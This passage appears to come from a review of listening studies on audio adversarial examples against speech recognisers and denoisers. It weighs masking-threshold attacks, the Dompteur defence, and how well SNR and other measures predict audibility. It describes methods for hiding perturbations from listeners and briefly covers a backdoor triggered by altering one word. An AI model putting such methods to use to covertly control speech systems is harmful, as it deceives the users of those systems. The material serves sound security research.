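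"Imperceptible" is therefore too strong for the masked clips when listeners can compare them with the original, though masking clearly made the perturbations much harder to notice. The experiments can't show how many decibels people tolerate under the peak formula, because Qin and colleagues don't report that figure for either attack and the 2018 method stops at a different level for each recording.

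### More noise that is harder to hear

In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) measured the amount of noise and how listeners judged it. One of their attacks kept the 2-norm of the perturbation small, and another used a masking threshold from the start. Twenty-five colleagues and friends took an online survey using their own headphones or speakers.

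| | Original | 2-norm attack | Masking attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average signal-to-noise ratio | – | 22.74 dB | 7.06 dB |
| Listeners called the clip clean | 82% | 14% | 36% |
| Listeners called it identical to the original | 90% | 0% | 44% |
| Listeners picked the original out of a pair | – | 80% | 80% |

At these averages, the masking attack's perturbation had about a fifth of the speech's energy, and the 2-norm attack's had about half a percent. The masking attack thus added about 37 times as much energy relative to the speech. Listeners were still more than twice as likely to call its clips clean, so a limit on total energy would have rejected the attack that people found harder to hear.

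The two attacks did equally badly when people had to pick the original out of a pair, which doesn't fit the other results well. Each percentage comes from only about 50 answers. The survey's audio player also showed a small waveform, and a perturbation with a fifth of the speech's energy might have been visible in it.

These results also count against a common rule of thumb. *SirenAttack* cites the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry for the rule that noise is imperceptible only if the signal-to-noise ratio is at least 20 dB, but sets it aside, arguing that some noise is acceptable if people still understand the recording. The 2-norm attack averaged more than 20 dB, and people heard something wrong in 86% of its clips. A ratio above 20 dB is evidently not enough to make noise imperceptible, though it may be necessary for some sounds.

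### The cost of surviving a room

A perturbation in an audio file reaches the speech recogniser unchanged, but one played through a loudspeaker picks up echoes first. These echoes made both the 2018 attack and the masked one fail in every simulated room that Qin and colleagues tried. To make an attack that works despite echoes, they passed the audio through a randomly chosen simulated room at each step, so that the perturbation had to work in many rooms. They then used the masking penalty to make it less noticeable.

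About half of these attacks succeeded in new simulated rooms, but listeners could usually hear them:

| Answer | Clean clip | Survives rooms | Survives rooms, with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clip contains some background noise | 6% | 100% | 83% |
| The clean clip of the two sounds more natural | – | 97% | 89% |
| The clip differs from the clean one | – | 95% | 71% |

In this test, 6% of listeners reported noise in the clean clips, compared with 19% in the earlier test. Qin and colleagues suggest that hearing some obviously noisy clips made the clean ones sound cleaner. A recording's score can therefore depend on the other clips in the test, which makes percentages from separate experiments hard to compare.

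Ettenhofer and colleagues had similar trouble. When they combined masking with training for echoes, the average signal-to-noise ratio dropped to 3.60 dB, and listeners called only 6% of the clips clean and none identical to the original. In their main test in a real office, with a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, no attack produced its whole target phrase.

### Removing what people cannot hear

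Masked attacks work because a speech recogniser uses parts of the sound that people can't hear. Eisenhofer and colleagues, who included Schönherr, built a defence called Dompteur that removes these parts. It calculates the masking thresholds of the incoming recording, sets everything below them to zero, and discards frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. They then retrained Kaldi on recordings filtered this way, so that it learned to recognise speech without the missing parts.

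The filter is meant to force the perturbation into the audible range, where a listener might notice it, but it doesn't stop an attacker from finding adversarial examples. A setting called Φ raises the thresholds by a chosen number of decibels, so the filter also removes some audible sounds.

Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked the system with full knowledge of the filter. They tried to make the system transcribe each of 50 recordings as "send secret financial report". They measured noise with the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which calculates the ratio in decibels for every 16 milliseconds of sound and averages the results. A negative figure means the perturbation has more energy than the speech. The table uses the least noisy successful attack on each recording.

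| System | Successes out of 50 | Average segmental ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack with masking | 37 | 8.71 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.36 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.71 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.14 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.62 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | – |

The paper's main claim is that the defence forces attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. That figure is the difference between 8.71 and −15.62, so it compares 37 successful attacks with only two. Removing only the inaudible sounds, at Φ = 0, forced the attacker to add about 5 dB more noise, and the attack worked on every recording. Most of the protection came from also removing quiet sounds that people can hear. The word error rate on unaltered speech rose modestly, from 5.90% for ordinary Kaldi to 6.10% at Φ = 0 and 7.83% at Φ = 14.

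In a listening test, 355 people on Mechanical Turk rated clips of speech, music and birdsong from 0 to 100. Each set contained the original, a deliberately ruined version, an attack on ordinary Kaldi and attacks on Dompteur at three settings. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that people could easily tell the attacks on Dompteur from clean recordings and from the attacks on ordinary Kaldi. The version heard and the listener's age, gender and language together accounted for 82% of the variation in the speech ratings.

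Including the original and the ruined version inflates that percentage, because people were bound to rate them very differently. The speech clips for the strongest setting also had to come from successful attacks, and the main experiment found only two. The direction of the result is still plausible, since noise with many times the energy of the speech is hard to miss.

### Conflicting results near −30 dB

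The idea that people tolerate perturbations up to a certain decibel level, as measured by the peak formula, seems to have spread without a listening test to support it. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019) cites earlier work for the claim that perturbations between −15 and −45 dB are "tolerable to human ears". This range is the same as the 95% interval in the 2018 attack on DeepSpeech, which measured the size of the perturbations and not how they sounded.

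On their page of sample recordings, Vadillo and Santana write that earlier work used a narrower convention, which assumed anything below −32 dB was acceptable. They disagree, describing the perturbations as easily detectable even when this formula gives a low level. Thirty-six people judged the recordings, according to *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning*, SoS-VO's summary of the research.

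Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022), in *On the Robustness of Non-Intrusive Speech Quality Model by Adversarial Examples*, reached the opposite conclusion with the same formula and a cap of −30 dB. They played 30 pairs of clips to 35 people and asked whether the two clips in each pair were identical. In 21 pairs, one clip was perturbed, and the other nine pairs were identical. At least 71% of the listeners called each pair identical. Two pairs had the most reports of a difference, ten each, and one of those pairs had no perturbation.

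Each listener gave between 8 and 17 correct answers, which Lin, Tseng and Tsao treat as guesswork because random answers would average 15. That comparison is wrong for listeners who tend to answer "identical", since someone who always gave that answer would score only 9. The listener who scored 17 must have noticed at least eight of the 21 perturbations, because only nine pairs were identical, but most listeners missed most of the changes.

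Several differences could explain why these listeners heard so little at −30 dB. The attack only had to change the output of DNSMOS, a network that predicts how people would rate speech quality. This is probably easier than producing a chosen sentence. The attack also penalised changes to the spectrum, and in the published example the perturbation occurs mostly during the words. Two of the three speech collections contained background noise, which could have covered some of the changes.

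Each perturbation that Vadillo and Santana studied had to work on many recordings, so the attacker couldn't hide it by fitting it around the words and pauses of any particular recording. Noise with a peak of about −30 dB can evidently be easy or hard to hear, depending on where the attack puts it.

### Tests on newer systems

Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked programs that remove background noise from speech and made them output gibberish. Listeners had heard earlier attacks that stayed near the masking threshold, so the researchers lowered every threshold by another 12 dB, which cuts the allowed amplitude to about a quarter. They also accounted for masking over time.

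With their method, a limit based on hearing can be almost as convenient as a peak limit. After each step, the program calculates the perturbation's spectrum and turns down any frequency that exceeds its threshold at that moment. This works like clipping pixel values, except that each frequency and moment has its own limit. The method fails for attacks that must still work when played in a room, because echoes mix the perturbation's values together. For those attacks, the researchers had to search for a permitted perturbation, and they lowered the thresholds by only 6 dB, which left slight crackling in the speech.

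Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers compared 12 pairs of clips, one clip in each pair with a perturbation and one without. They averaged 59% correct, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% interval starts at 47.8%, so the result could be chance, but the study is too small to rule out that some people heard the noise. Scores varied considerably between listeners and between clips. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that a less cautious statistical test might have found the result significant.

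Studies from 2026 tend to test whether people still understand the speech. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) attacks several sizes of Whisper by changing a network's internal representation of the speech and generating new audio from it. People who transcribed the new audio had a word error rate of 5.47%. The decibel limit is poorly suited to this kind of attack, because generated audio can differ from the original at every sample and still sound much like it.

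*GhostWord* (2026) studies a related threat, a backdoor that an attacker plants in a speech recogniser during training and later triggers by altering one word. Twenty people listened to altered recordings and tried to pick the altered word from three candidates or answer "none". They were right 42.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random answers. They rated the altered word clear or understandable in 94.7% of cases.

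### How well computed measures predict what people hear

Liu, Sang and colleagues ran the largest of these listening studies for *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025). They altered ten-second music clips in six ways to make 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips. Two hundred volunteers, 50 of them with a background in music, rated how similar the clips in a pair sounded, with at least five people rating each pair. In a second test, volunteers heard two altered versions of a clip and chose the one closer to the original.

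The researchers then checked how closely various measures' rankings of the altered clips matched the listeners' rankings. The table shows the rank correlations for the second test.

| Measure | What it compares | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Energy of the music and of the change | 0.26 |
| PEMO-Q | Outputs of a model of human hearing | 0.31 |
| Log-spectral distance | Levels at each frequency | 0.32 |
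| Fréchet audio distance with VGGish | Features from a general audio network | 0.33 |
| Fréchet audio distance with MERT | Features from a network trained on music | 0.44 |
| PAMT | Features that Liu and colleagues trained for this purpose | 0.65 |

The signal-to-noise ratio did even worse against the similarity ratings from the first test, scoring 0.18. Three measures designed for speech scored between 0.21 and 0.27 in the second test, so on music they were no better than the signal-to-noise ratio. Liu and colleagues didn't test the peak formula.

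The researchers made the 18,000 altered clips by imitating attacks with random noise, pitch shifts of up to five semitones, speed changes of up to 20%, and compression of the difference between loud and quiet passages. None of the clips came from an actual attack. Some of these changes make the signal-to-noise ratio a poor measure of what listeners hear. If a clip plays slightly faster, its samples no longer line up with the original's and the ratio drops sharply, however similar the two sound. The ratio would probably match listeners' judgments better for perturbations that only add noise. Eisenhofer and colleagues, who studied such perturbations, report that their segmental version of the ratio agreed with listeners' ratings.

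Even for added noise, a higher ratio does not always mean that a clip sounds better. Schönherr and colleagues report a ratio of 21.76 dB for attacks that could exceed the hearing thresholds by 20 dB, and 19.38 dB for attacks that had to stay within them. The first group is cleaner by this measure, but listeners gave the second group slightly higher ratings on average, although the difference was too small to be statistically significant.

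PAMT has the best score in the table, 0.65, but it was tested on the same kinds of change it was trained on. Its training also used the settings that produced each change, such as the size of a pitch shift, and somebody judging an unknown attack wouldn't have those settings.

As with images, an attacker can mislead measures that rely on neural networks. When Schwarzer and colleagues used such measures as the goal of their attack, the search produced noise that fooled the measure instead of making the speech unintelligible. Lin, Tseng and Tsao designed their attack to fool such a measure. In one example, a perturbation at −36 dB lowered a recording's overall DNSMOS quality score from 3.73 to 1.0 on a five-point scale.

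In an account of the research from the University of the Basque Country, Vadillo says that different types of audio will probably need different measures. He also says that these measures should take into account the parts of a recording where a perturbation is easiest to detect.
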